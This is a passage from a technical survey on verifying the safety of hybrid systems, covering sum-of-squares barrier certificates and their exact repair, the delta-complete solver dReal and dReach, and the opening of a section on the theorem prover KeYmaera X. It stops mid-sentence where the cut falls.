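The method adds multipliers for conditions that only have to hold on part of the state space. In the first example, the starting set is where 1 − x² ≥ 0. The identity −B = 2 − x² = 1 + 1 · (1 − x²) proves that B ≤ 0 on this set, because both terms on the right are nonnegative there. Similarly, B = 2 + 1 · (x² − 4) shows that B is positive where x² ≥ 4. In larger problems, the multipliers are unknown sums of squares.

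Finding the squares can be turned into finding a matrix. For p = x⁴ − x² + 1, the monomials that could occur in the polynomials being squared are z = (1, x, x²). We write p = zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, known as a Gram matrix. Comparing coefficients gives the linear equations q₁₁ = 1, q₃₃ = 1, q₁₂ = q₂₃ = 0 and 2q₁₃ + q₂₂ = −1. These leave one free parameter t, with q₁₃ = −t and q₂₂ = 2t − 1.

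The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some choice of t makes Q positive semidefinite, meaning that Q has no negative eigenvalues. Here any t from ½ to 1 works, and t = 1 gives the two squares above. Finding a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy given linear equations is a semidefinite program, which numerical solvers handle efficiently. The unknown coefficients of B appear in the same equations, so the solver finds the certificate and the evidence for it together.

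The search for a sum-of-squares proof can fail on a true inequality, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. The Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y², is one example. The matrices used in the search also grow with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree 4, the matrix has 66 rows with 10 variables and 5,151 with 100.

### What a tolerance lets through

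A semidefinite solver stops when its matrix satisfies the equations and the eigenvalue condition to within a tolerance, often around 10⁻⁸. The polynomial (x² − 1)² − 10⁻⁸ equals −10⁻⁸ at x = 1, so it isn't a sum of squares. But the Gram matrix of (x² − 1)² is positive semidefinite and reproduces every coefficient of this polynomial except the constant term, where it is off by 10⁻⁸. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ can therefore accept that matrix.

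An error this small can make a safety verdict false. Suppose x′ = 10⁻⁸ − (x² − 1)², the system starts at 0.99996, and every x ≥ 1.00004 is unsafe. The candidate B = x − 1 is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe set, and it never increases if (x² − 1)² − 10⁻⁸ is never negative. A program that accepts the solver's result would report the system safe. But x′ is positive between about 0.99995 and 1.00005, and the state reaches the unsafe set after about 11,000 time units. The example is contrived, and if the system had started at 0.999, it would have stayed below 0.99995 and the verdict would have been right.

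The tolerance also applies to coefficients, so the polynomial's values can be off by much more. An error of 10⁻⁹ in the coefficient of x⁴ changes the value by 1,000 at x = 1,000. *Piecewise Robust Barrier Tubes for Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Uncertainty* (Kong, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) warns that sum-of-squares programming sometimes gives a "fake solution" for numerical reasons. The paper uses linear programming instead, writing each polynomial as a non-negative combination of products of the linear inequalities that define the region. This restricts the method to regions with flat faces.

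Solving the semidefinite program exactly is not always a practical remedy, because the exact answer can be impossible to write down. *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients* (Peyrl and Parrilo, 2008) cites a 20 × 20 problem with 105 equations whose optimal solution is a root of polynomials of degree about 1.67 × 10⁴¹. A proof of safety needs only a matrix that satisfies the equations exactly and has no negative eigenvalues, and this matrix need not be optimal. If there are many such matrices, some near the numerical answer have simple fractions as entries.

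### Rounding and projecting back

Peyrl and Parrilo's repair starts from the numerical matrix. For x⁴ − x² + 1, a solver that targets the middle of the permitted range returns t ≈ 0.7676, an approximation of (1 + √13)/6, so q₁₃ ≈ −0.7676 and q₂₂ ≈ 0.5352.

The first step is to round the entries to fractions. Rounding to one decimal gives q₁₃ = −0.8 and q₂₂ = 0.5. These values no longer satisfy the equation for x², because 2q₁₃ + q₂₂ is now −1.1 instead of −1.

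The second step projects the matrix back onto the exact equations by spreading each error evenly over the entries that contribute to it. Three entries contribute to x², namely q₁₃, its mirror image q₃₁, and q₂₂. Each goes up by 1/30, which gives q₁₃ = −23/30 and q₂₂ = 8/15, and the equation now holds exactly.

The last step checks in exact arithmetic that the matrix is still positive semidefinite. A version of Gaussian elimination does this and produces the squares along the way:

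x⁴ − x² + 1 = (x² − 23/30)² + (8/15)x² + 371/900.

Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out, without trusting the solver or the rounding. In Peyrl and Parrilo's implementation, solving the semidefinite program took most of the time, so the exact steps added comparatively little time.

They also proved a sufficient condition for the repair to succeed. Let ε be the smallest eigenvalue of the numerical matrix, δ its distance from satisfying the equations exactly, and τ the distance that rounding moves it. If τ² + δ² ≤ ε², the repaired matrix is positive semidefinite. In the example, ε is about 0.23, δ is practically zero and τ is about 0.06, so even rounding to one decimal was safe. Like flowpipe tools that ignore rounding error, the method depends on a margin, but here the program checks at the end whether the margin was large enough.

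Peyrl and Parrilo published worked examples but no success rate. One example is more significant than they suggest. For the polynomial x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ − 4xyz + x + y + z, they quote an earlier numerical lower bound of −2.11291382. That bound is wrong, because the polynomial is about −2.11291388 at x = y = −1.10227 and z = 0.9882. Their own bound, −35448817/16777216, is about −2.11291415 and comes with an exact proof. The numerical bound was off by only 6 × 10⁻⁸, an error the tolerance permits.

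The method has also worked on much larger problems. *Exact certification in global polynomial optimization via sums-of-squares of rational functions* (2012) reports exact lower bounds for Rump's model problem, a standard test about products of polynomials, using semidefinite programs with thousands of variables. It also covers polynomials like Motzkin's, which are sums of squares only when multiplied by a suitable positive polynomial.

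### Checking the squares in a theorem prover

Even an exact certificate leaves the question of who checks it. Harrison (2007), in *Verifying Nonlinear Real Formulas via Sums of Squares*, connected a semidefinite solver to HOL Light, a theorem prover with a small proof-checking core like Isabelle's. The solver searches outside the prover and the result is rounded to fractions. HOL Light then proves the identity itself. One of Harrison's examples is

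23x² + 6xy + 3y² − 20x + 5 = 5(2x − 1)² + 3(x + y)².

Finding the right-hand side takes some work, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. A bug in the solver can therefore waste time or leave a true statement unproved, but it can't lead HOL Light to accept a false one. Harrison reported "some successes as well as difficulties". The difficulties include polynomials whose minimum is exactly zero, where rounding easily destroys the property the proof needs.

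The same design is still in use. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists a sum-of-squares tactic for the proof assistant Lean that follows Harrison's paper. The tactic calls the numerical solver CSDP and has Lean check the result. Its test suite includes the Motzkin polynomial, on which the tactic has to fail.

### Bounding the error instead of removing it

Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan instead proved that an exact matrix exists close to the numerical one, without computing the exact matrix.

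The rounded matrix from the example, before projection, has q₁₃ = −0.8 and q₂₂ = 0.5, and correcting its error means changing three entries by 1/30 each. Adding a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are at most 1/30 in absolute value shifts each eigenvalue by at most 3/30, or 0.1. The smallest eigenvalue of the rounded matrix is 0.2, so we know the corrected matrix has no negative eigenvalue without having to write that matrix out.

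The program still has to prove that the smallest eigenvalue is at least 0.1. It subtracts 0.1 and a tiny extra allowance from each diagonal entry, then attempts a Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as a triangular matrix times its own transpose and fails if the matrix has a clearly negative eigenvalue. A known bound on the factorisation's rounding error determines the size of the allowance, so a successful factorisation is a rigorous proof even though the whole check runs in ordinary floating point. Roux later worked on a version for the proof assistant Coq, so that users no longer have to trust the rounding bound.

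A bound of this kind can also cover infinitely many polynomials. Yang, Wu and Lin (2013), in *Exact Safety Verification of Interval Hybrid Systems Based on Symbolic-Numeric Computation*, consider systems whose coefficients are known only to lie in certain intervals. In one example, the coefficient of x₁² ranges from 1.1852 to 1.2593, and two other coefficients also vary. The Gram matrix for the interval midpoints has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.0461, and the uncertainty can shift it by at most 0.0422, so every polynomial in the family is non-negative. The test would have failed if the intervals had been a tenth wider.

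### Exact certificates for hybrid systems

*Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2011) applies rounding to whole safety proofs, in which several conditions share the same unknown function. The algorithm first rounds the coefficients of the barrier function to fractions with a common denominator of at most 1,000, then rounds the multipliers. With these fixed, it solves for the remaining Gram matrices again, improves them by Gauss–Newton iteration (repeated small corrections that reduce the errors in the equations), and rounds and projects them. If every matrix passes the exact check, the system is safe. Otherwise the algorithm reports that it found no certificate.

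One example has two variables, x and y, which both stay between 1 and 5. The solver found no certificate until the permitted degree reached 4. It then returned a numerical polynomial with coefficients of about 10⁻⁶ on x⁴ and y⁴. Rounding removed these two terms, so the exact certificate has degree 3 and is simpler than the approximate one.

Lin and colleagues obtained exact proofs for all three of their systems, including a predator–prey model with two modes. Yang and colleagues reported certificates for all five of theirs, including a jet engine model and a pair of connected water tanks. The tank equations contain square roots, which the method replaces with polynomials plus intervals that cover the error. These eight successes are limited evidence, because all the systems have just two variables and both groups chose them to illustrate the method. Lin and colleagues also note that their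 algorithm can fail on systems that do have a certificate.

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if it is used to check the wrong condition. Yang and colleagues reverse the signs, so their function φ is non-negative on the reachable side, and their theorem requires φ to increase strictly wherever φ ≥ 0. In the jet engine model, the origin is an equilibrium, a state that the system never leaves. The published φ is about 6.8 there and its rate of change is exactly zero, so the strict condition fails and the theorem as stated doesn't cover this certificate. The certificate may still be valid under a weaker condition, such as one that applies only near φ = 0.

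### Why singular matrices resist repair

Equilibria also make rounding difficult. If a polynomial p is zero at some point, then zᵀQz = 0 there, and for a positive semidefinite Q this is possible only if Qz = 0. So Q has an eigenvalue of zero, and ε in Peyrl and Parrilo's condition can be at most zero, so the condition allows no rounding error.

The polynomial (x² − 1)² is zero at 1 and −1. Its Gram matrices have q₁₁ = q₃₃ = 1, q₁₃ = −t and q₂₂ = 2t − 2. If t is below 1, q₂₂ is negative. If t is above 1, the corner entries give a negative eigenvalue, 1 − t. The matrix is therefore positive semidefinite only when t = 1. A solver might return 0.9999998, and the repair then succeeds only if this is rounded to exactly 1. Here it probably would be, but in a large matrix hundreds of entries may all have to be rounded to the right values.

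Such zeros are hard to avoid in safety proofs. The state doesn't change at an equilibrium, so the rate of change of any barrier function is zero there. In the first example, the rate was −2x⁴, which is zero at x = 0. That case is easy to repair because polynomials whose squares add up to 2x⁴ can contain only the monomial x². Dropping 1 and x from the list shrinks the Gram matrix to the single number 2, which isn't singular. Peyrl and Parrilo use a general rule to remove monomials that can't occur.

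Other zeros take more work. In *Facial reduction for exact polynomial sum of squares decomposition*, Laplagne computes them symbolically and then searches only among matrices that satisfy Qz = 0 at each one. For (x² − 1)², the two zeros give z = (1, 1, 1) and z = (1, −1, 1). All matrices that send both vectors to zero are multiples of a single matrix, so only one positive number is left to find, and a small rounding error will not make it negative. However, finding the zeros of a polynomial in many variables is itself a hard symbolic problem.

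Sometimes there is no rational solution to round to. In 2008 Peyrl and Parrilo described it as an open question whether every polynomial with rational coefficients that is a sum of squares is also a sum of squares of polynomials with rational coefficients. We now know that some are not. A method by Yang and colleagues can still work in such cases. It treats the coefficients inside the squares as unknowns in a system of equations and uses interval arithmetic to prove that a real solution lies near the numerical one. This test can also fail on non-negative polynomials.

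### How current tools treat the last step

*PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) describes a Python tool that searches in parallel for polynomial barrier certificates of degree 2, 4, 6 and so on. For a deterministic system, the tool stops at the first certificate it finds. For a system with random disturbances, it waits for all the searches to finish and returns the certificate with the best guarantee.

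In the random case, B may rise by up to c per step on average. If B is at most γ at the start and at least λ on the unsafe set, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least 1 − (γ + cT)/λ. With γ = 0.01, c = 0.001, λ = 1 and T = 20, this lower bound is 97 percent. Wooding and colleagues tried the tool on a DC motor, a jet engine and an eight-dimensional system, among others.

PRoTECT solves its semidefinite programs with either Mosek or CVXOPT, both of which compute in floating point. The published algorithm keeps a polynomial "if barrier is SOS" and returns it without rounding to fractions or checking the result exactly. PRoTECT appeared more than 15 years after Peyrl and Parrilo's paper, but its certificates are still of the kind that the methods above were designed to repair. Most of them are probably valid, since a typical certificate has a margin far larger than 10⁻⁸, but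 the algorithm doesn't prove that any particular one is. A user who wants a proof can repair PRoTECT's polynomial with another program. Cifuentes, Kahle and colleagues, including Peyrl and Parrilo, provide one in *SumsOfSquares.m2*, which attempts the exact decomposition automatically in the algebra system Macaulay2.

PRoTECT took part in the 2026 competition for nonlinear systems alongside the theorem prover KeYmaera X and four reachability tools. Geretti and colleagues report the results on seven benchmarks without ranking the tools. Their report therefore includes both certificates that hold to within a tolerance and proofs derived from axioms.

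Wooding and colleagues knew of only one other tool dedicated to barrier certificates, FOSSIL, which checks candidates during the search. It proposes a candidate, which can also be a neural network, and an SMT solver looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. FOSSIL uses any such state in the next round of the search. This loop may never end, whereas PRoTECT tries a fixed list of degrees and stops. When FOSSIL accepts a candidate, the result is as reliable as the SMT solver's answer that no violation exists.

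## dReal: a solver that states its numerical tolerance

dReal is an SMT solver for formulas that can contain polynomials, sines, exponentials and the solutions of differential equations. Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke began developing it at Carnegie Mellon University around 2012. Like the semidefinite solvers that find barrier certificates, it computes with floating-point numbers and accepts small errors, but its errors can go in only one direction. If dReal works as designed and answers "unsatisfiable", the formula has no solution at all. Only the opposite answer is subject to a tolerance, which the user chooses.

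### Where exact solving fails

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there exists" is true. Such algorithms use quantifier elimination, which rewrites a statement into an equivalent one without "for all" or "there exists". Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, point out that deciding these statements takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even for linear formulas. For example, the doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) is about 4 billion at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6.

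No algorithm can decide every formula that includes the sine function. The value of sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so a formula with sines can express the claim that a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. Differential equations raise the same difficulty, because sine is the solution of a simple one. Gao (2014) notes in *Descriptive Control Theory* that most differential equations also have no solution that can be written as a formula.

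Such functions are common in practice. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, depends on hundreds of inequalities, many involving arctangents and square roots. Hales proved them with numerical methods, and the Flyspeck project set out to verify the whole proof formally.

One remedy is to run a numerical algorithm in exact arithmetic, and another is to validate its result afterwards, as Peyrl and Parrilo did for sums of squares. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) objects that both give up some of the power of numerical methods and are usually hard to implement. It instead changes the decision problem so that a numerical algorithm can solve it correctly.

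### The two permitted answers

Any formula of this kind can be written with constraints of the form t ≥ 0 or t > 0. Its δ-weakening replaces each 0 with −δ, where δ is a small positive number, so an equation f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ. Every solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, which may have other solutions too.

A δ-complete solver always stops with one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means the original formula has no solution, and "δ-satisfiable" means the weakened formula has one. When both are true, the solver may give either answer.

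The claim that some x between −1 and 1 has x² at most −0.001 is false, since squares are never negative. With δ = 0.01, the weakened claim is that some x has x² at most 0.009, which is true at x = 0, so the solver may return either "unsatisfiable" or "δ-satisfiable". With δ = 0.0005, the weakened claim is that some x has x² at most −0.0005, which is still false, so the solver must return "unsatisfiable".

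In verification, the formula usually describes an unsafe run. Suppose the thermostat must not cool to 18 degrees in its first time unit. The formula asks for a time t between 0 and 1 with 20e^(−0.1t) ≤ 18. No such t exists, because the temperature only falls to about 18.097. With δ = 0.01, the solver must answer "unsatisfiable", which proves the system safe for that time unit. With δ = 0.1, the limit becomes 18.1, and the solver may answer "δ-satisfiable" and return a time close to 1. That answer means the system is unsafe or would become unsafe if the constraints changed by at most δ.

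The tolerance applies to the formula as written. The constraint 1,000x² ≤ −1 is equivalent to x² ≤ −0.001, but with δ = 0.01 it only loosens to 1,000x² ≤ −0.99, so the solver must return "unsatisfiable". Changing the unit from degrees to millidegrees has a similar effect. A user who wants δ to represent a physical margin has to scale every constraint accordingly.

### Why the weaker question is decidable

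Gao and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always give one of the two answers, under two main assumptions. Each variable must lie in a bounded interval, and each function must be computable throughout those intervals, meaning a program can approximate its value to any requested precision. Polynomials, sines and exponentials qualify, as do solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, whose rates of change at any two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states.

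For an equation f(x) = 0, the algorithm in the proof chooses grid points so close together that f changes by less than δ/4 between any x and some nearby grid point. It then computes f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If any computed value is below δ/2 in absolute value, then |f| is below 5δ/8 at that point, so the weakened equation has a solution. Otherwise |f| is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore at least δ/8 everywhere, so the original equation has no solution.

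The algorithm avoids the obstacle that Platzer and Clarke identified for methods that only sample a function, because it also uses a bound on how much the function can change between samples. A program can find such a bound for any function that is computable on a bounded interval.

An example adapted from Gao and colleagues shows why both the tolerance and the bounds are necessary. For any computer program, let a be 2⁻ᵏ if the program halts at step k, and 0 if it never halts. We can compute a to any precision by running the program for enough steps, but deciding whether a is exactly 0 would solve the halting problem. With δ = 0.001, ten steps are enough. If the program has halted by then, a is positive, so "a = 0" is unsatisfiable. If it hasn't, a is below 0.001, so "δ-satisfiable" is correct.

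With no limit on x, the equation ax = 1 has a solution exactly when the program halts. The tolerance doesn't help, because 0 times x is never close to 1. If x can be at most 1,000, values of a below about 0.001 no longer matter, and a few steps are again enough.

For formulas with polynomials, sines and exponentials, the relaxed problem is NP-complete, as is finding a bad input to a ReLU network. With differential equations, it can be PSPACE-complete. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but they may take longer than those in NP. Both completeness results assume a limit on how deeply the formula nests functions.

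The grid needs too many points to be practical. For x² + 0.001 = 0 on the interval from −1 to 1 with δ = 0.0005, it needs 32,001 points. With the same spacing in ten variables, it would need about 10⁴⁵.

### Pruning, splitting and stopping

dReal replaces the grid with interval constraint propagation inside a SAT search. A SAT solver decides formulas made of true-or-false variables. Here it treats each constraint as one such variable and proposes a set of constraints that would make the whole formula true. Interval constraint propagation then checks whether those constraints have a common solution. If they don't, the SAT solver proposes another set, and when no set remains, dReal answers "unsatisfiable".

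The propagation starts from a box with one interval per variable and prunes it by removing parts that cannot contain a solution. Suppose the constraints are y = x and y = x², with x between 0.2 and 0.8 and y between 0 and 1. The first constraint limits y to between 0.2 and 0.8. Since x² is at most 0.64, the second constraint lowers the upper limit of y to 0.64. Since y is at least 0.2, it also raises the lower limit of x to √0.2, or about 0.447. The first constraint now limits both variables to between 0.447 and 0.64. Then x² is at most 0.41, while y is at least 0.447, so the box is empty and the constraints have no common solution in the starting box.

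When pruning stops making progress, the solver splits an interval in two and treats each part separately. For example, x² − x + 0.3 = 0 has no solution for x between 0 and 1, because the left-hand side is never below 0.05. But interval arithmetic bounds x² and x separately and gives a range from −0.7 to 1.3, which includes zero. A solver that only evaluates the expression on whole intervals has to split 14 times before every range excludes zero. Better pruning would reduce the number of splits.

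Splitting can also end with the answer "δ-satisfiable". The solver returns this when a piece's range still contains zero but is narrower than δ, because every point in the piece then satisfies the weakened equation. With δ = 0.5, this can happen on the piece from 0.25 to 0.5, where the computed range is −0.1375 to 0.3. This is a false alarm, since the original equation has no solution, but the solver's guarantee permits it. With δ = 0.04, no piece meets the condition, and the solver proves that there is no solution.

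Gao and colleagues proved that this algorithm is δ-complete exactly when pruning never enlarges a box, never discards a solution, and never keeps a box on which the computed range excludes zero. Discarding a solution could make an "unsatisfiable" answer wrong. The third condition guards against wrong "δ-satisfiable" answers, which could occur if pruning returned x = 1 for x² + 1 = 0, where the left-hand side is 2.

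The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives a million boxes with six variables and 10²⁰ with 20. Halving δ can double the number of parts per variable, which multiplies the number of boxes by about a million when there are 20 variables. Pruning often avoids most of this work, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Differential equations and dReach

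*Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) extended pruning to differential equations. It treats an equation as a constraint on the starting state, the final state and the elapsed time, so intervals for any two can narrow the third.

Suppose the thermostat is off, and the temperature starts between 19 and 21 degrees and ends between 17 and 18 after at most one time unit. Starting from at least 19, the temperature cannot end below 17.19. Falling from 19 to 18 takes 0.54 time units, so the elapsed time is at least 0.54. Running the equation backwards from 18 for one time unit gives 19.89, so the starting temperature is at most 19.89. Each narrower interval can help narrow the others further.

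The solver gets these bounds from CAPD, a library that encloses the solutions of differential equations in intervals. dReal therefore contains a flowpipe method and can fail when that method does. The proof of δ-completeness assumes that the enclosure tightens as the starting box shrinks. Gao and colleagues added this condition after Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle pointed out technical difficulties.

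dReach applies dReal to hybrid systems. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, describe how it turns a question about runs into a formula. For a run with two jumps, the formula states that the first state is a permitted starting state, that each of three stretches of motion follows its mode's differential equation, that each jump meets its jump condition, and that the last state is unsafe. For modes with invariants, it also states that the invariant holds at every moment in between. dReach checks runs with no jumps, one jump and so on up to a chosen limit, with a limit on the time between jumps. It answers either "safe" within those limits or "δ-unsafe".

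A flowpipe tool has to follow every set that overlaps a switching condition, while dReach needs to find only one bad run, and the SAT solver chooses which sequence of modes to try. The table shows some results from the 2013 and 2014 papers. The variables in the table are those in the formula, which contains a new copy of the state for each stretch of motion.

| Model | Paper | Jumps | Variables | δ | Answer | Seconds |
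|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 2013 | 55 | 616 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 19,990 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2014 | 23 | 293 | 0.001 | δ-satisfiable | 135 |
| Quadcopter | 2014 | 3 | 161 | 0.01 | δ-satisfiable | 13.8 |
| Quadcopter, another query | 2014 | 3 | 161 | 0.01 | unsatisfiable | 2.8 |
| Prostate cancer treatment | 2014 | 2 | 41 | 0.002 | δ-satisfiable | 363 |
| Electronic oscillator | 2014 | 11 | 174 | 0.01 | unsatisfiable | 1.0 |
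| Bouncing ball with air drag | 2013 | 40 | 246 | 0.01 | unsatisfiable | 0.27 |

The largest formula, with 280 differential equations, took about five and a half hours. dReal returned "δ-satisfiable", meaning it had found an approximate run and had not proved anything safe. Gao and colleagues compared runs on this heart model with simulations, which is a reasonable check but doesn't make the runs exact. All the "unsatisfiable" answers in the two papers took less than ten seconds. They are real proofs, but they give little evidence of how well the solver performs when it has to rule out a large space by splitting.

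The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The cancer model, with 41 variables, took more than twice as long as the heart model, with 293. Gao and colleagues report a system with just three state variables and mild nonlinear terms that Flow* enclosed efficiently. dReach did not finish on it in a reasonable time because CAPD's enclosure grew too fast. They suggest replacing CAPD with a better reachability tool in such cases.

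Other researchers have built on this approach. *Towards Personalized Prostate Cancer Therapy Using Delta-Reachability Analysis* (2014) uses it to search for parameter values in a model of the disease. In *ProbReach* (2014), Shmarov and Zuliani handle systems with random starting conditions by computing an interval guaranteed to contain the probability of reaching the unsafe region. They acknowledge that enlarging that region by δ "leads to false alarms".

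### Conditions that must hold everywhere

Some design problems require values that work in every case. For example, minimizing f means finding an x such that f(x) ≤ f(y) for all y. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, extended dReal to formulas of this kind. Their algorithm looks for a y that violates the condition for some x in the current box, and uses this y to prune the box.

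The search for y is itself approximate, so it might return a y that doesn't violate the condition, and pruning would then make no progress. To prevent this, the algorithm looks for a violation larger than the search's own tolerance. If the overall tolerance is 0.05, it looks for a violation of at least 0.0495, with a search tolerance of 0.049. Any y it returns then violates the condition by at least 0.0005. If it finds none, the condition holds to within 0.0495, which is inside the overall tolerance.

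Kong and colleagues tested the method on 24 optimisation problems, nearly all with two variables, using δ = 0.0001. One function has 252,004 local minima, and the solver found its global minimum in less than a hundredth of a second. The slowest problem took 42 seconds. For Simionescu's function, their table lists −0.07262 as the known minimum and −0.07200 as the solver's result. The solver's result is correct, because the standard version of the problem minimises 0.1xy where x² + y² is at most 1.44, so 0.1xy can't be below −0.072.

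The solver also found two Lyapunov functions, which prove stability because they are positive away from an equilibrium and decrease along every trajectory. Finding the one for a damped pendulum took 44 seconds with δ = 0.05. The formula required the function to exceed 0.5 and its rate of change to be below −0.5, so both values keep the right sign even after these bounds are loosened by 0.05. With such a margin, a "δ-satisfiable" answer can guarantee an exact property, although the loosening also slightly shrinks the region where the guarantee holds.

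The other system was a damped oscillator with x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂ − (2 + sin t)x₁. After 27 seconds, the solver returned

V = 54.6950x₁x₂ + 90.2849x₁² + 50.5376x₂².

The formula covered only times between 0.1 and 1, and V does decrease throughout that interval. But V increases at t = π/2 when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.76, so V doesn't prove that the oscillator is stable for all time. Variables must have bounds, but since sin t repeats, limiting t to between 0 and 2π would have covered every case.

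### Proofs of "unsatisfiable" answers

The guarantee also depends on a correct implementation. In *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) describe a bug they encountered while building dReal. When rounding upward, the standard C library in a then-current version of Ubuntu returned a value greater than 10⁵³ for the sine of −2.437592. Outward rounding is supposed to make interval arithmetic safe, but here it triggered the error. Such an error could cause a solver to discard a box that contains a solution.

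A "δ-satisfiable" answer is easy to check by substituting the returned values. For an "unsatisfiable" answer, dReal can record its search as a proof tree. The root is the claim that the starting box contains no solution. Each split or pruning step divides a claim about a box into claims about smaller boxes, and a checker confirms that the smaller boxes cover the original. The branches end in simple facts such as "y = x² has no solution with x between 1.7 and 2 and y between 1 and 2". The checker confirms this fact by computing that y − x² lies between −3 and −0.89.

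The solver also prunes with methods that the checker doesn't have, such as Newton iteration, so the checker can't always confirm a fact directly. When it can't, it divides the box further and calls the solver to produce a more detailed proof.

Gao and colleagues tried this on 916 inequalities from the Flyspeck project, using dReal to search for a counterexample to each. With δ = 0.001 and a five-minute limit, dReal returned "unsatisfiable" for 107, which means it proved those inequalities. The checker confirmed 72 of the 107 proofs.

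Checking took much longer than solving. One inequality, whose proof had more than two million lines, took 1.7 seconds to solve and 204 seconds to check. For another, the solver found a proof of only 11 lines in a hundredth of a second, but the checker divided it into 8,191 subproblems and still ran out of time. A branch-and-prune proof has no short certificate, such as a sum of squares, so the checker must repeat the evaluation for every box.

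With these proofs, users no longer have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust the checker and its interval arithmetic. Gao and colleagues left a version inside a standard proof assistant for future work.

### Whether a δ-unsafe system is safe

Gao and colleagues defend the tolerance by arguing that if a small perturbation would make a system unsafe, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". Even a false alarm therefore reveals a weakness that an exact solver would miss.

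This is convincing when the numbers in the formula come from measurements. In the railway crossing, the gate closes in time if the controller reacts in less than 9.8 seconds. With a reaction time of 9.795 seconds and δ = 0.01, the solver may report the crossing as δ-unsafe. The design is safe as specified, but an engineer should want to know that a controller five milliseconds slower would make it unsafe.

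It is less convincing for long runs, because dReach loosens every constraint separately. If a variable should keep its value through 20 jumps, a loosened run with δ = 0.01 can shift it by 0.01 at each jump, or 0.2 in total. Unstable motion can enlarge these shifts. The reported run may then be far from anything the real system could do.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence doesn't apply to pure mathematics, where a theorem is either true or false. There, they advise retrying with a smaller δ until the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This may never happen if a condition holds with no margin. For the system x′ = −x³ and the barrier certificate x² − 2, the certificate's rate of change is −2x⁴. To check that this is never positive, a solver looks for an x with −2x⁴ > 0. No such x exists, but the weakened condition −2x⁴ > −δ is true at x = 0 for every positive δ, so "δ-satisfiable"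 is always a permitted answer.

The same thing happens at any equilibrium, where exact sum-of-squares certificates also have difficulty. A common remedy is to exclude a small region around the equilibrium. Kong and colleagues excluded a disc of radius 0.1 in both of their stability problems, so their formulas don't cover behavior inside it.

The idea that robustness makes verification easier is older than dReal. Gao and colleagues credit Fränzle as one of the first to recognise it, in a 1999 paper on polynomial hybrid systems. In 2002, Stefan Ratschan studied when a formula keeps its truth value under small perturbations. Ratschan, Peter Franek and Piotr Zgliczynski later gave an algorithm for systems of equations that stops on every robust input but may run forever on others. A δ-complete solver always stops, but gives an ambiguous answer near the boundary. Gao and colleagues proved that,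 for undecidable theories, no algorithm can always tell whether a formula is robust, so a user has no general way to recognise a false alarm.

These results are consistent with the finding that undecidability mostly survives when every run of a hybrid automaton carries some error. That finding applies to algorithms that must give the exact answer for the noisy system, where runs can make any number of jumps. dReach limits the number of jumps and may return either answer when the system is within δ of being unsafe.

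*Railway Scheduling Using Boolean Satisfiability Modulo Simulations* (2022) avoids undecidability differently. It also works with formulas that contain differential equations, but it gives them an alternative meaning based on floating-point numbers and simulation. An "unsatisfiable" answer therefore applies to the simulated trajectories and doesn't by itself rule out a solution of the original equations.

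## KeYmaera X: theorem proving with numerical help

André Platzer's research group began developing KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, at Carnegie Mellon University. Its proofs can cover unlimited time, any number of mode switches and constants with no fixed value, and they need no numerical tolerance. dReach offers none of this, but KeYmaera X needs somebody to supply the main idea of each proof, usually an invariant, which is a condition that stays true once it is true. That used to require an expert. KeYmaera X can now also take invariants from numerical solvers and language models, because a small exact program checks each one before it is used in a proof.

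### A braking car

KeYmaera X uses differential dynamic logic, which describes a hybrid system as a program. The program can assign a value to a variable, test a condition, choose between two actions, repeat itself, or follow a differential equation for any length of time. If α is such a program, the formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α. Since a run can stop at any moment, φ must also be true throughout every run.

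Suppose a car at position x with speed v brakes at a constant rate b, and there is an obstacle at position m. The claim that the car never passes the obstacle is

v ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ x + v²/(2b) ≤ m → [{x′ = v, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0}] x ≤ m.

The part before the arrow gives the starting conditions. The condition after the & sign, called a domain constraint, ends the motion when the car stops, so it doesn't roll backwards.

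The proof uses the quantity E = x + v²/(2b). The first term changes at the rate v, and the second at the rate 2v · (−b)/(2b) = −v. The two rates add up to zero, so E stays at its starting value, which is at most m. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, x is at most E and therefore at most m.

This argument works for every b above 0. At 20 metres per second, it covers both a car with b = 5, which needs 40 metres to stop, and a car with b = 0.001, which needs 200 kilometres and about five and a half hours.

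A more realistic car also accelerates. Suppose its controller chooses between accelerating at a rate A and braking, and it chooses again at least every ε seconds. It may accelerate only if

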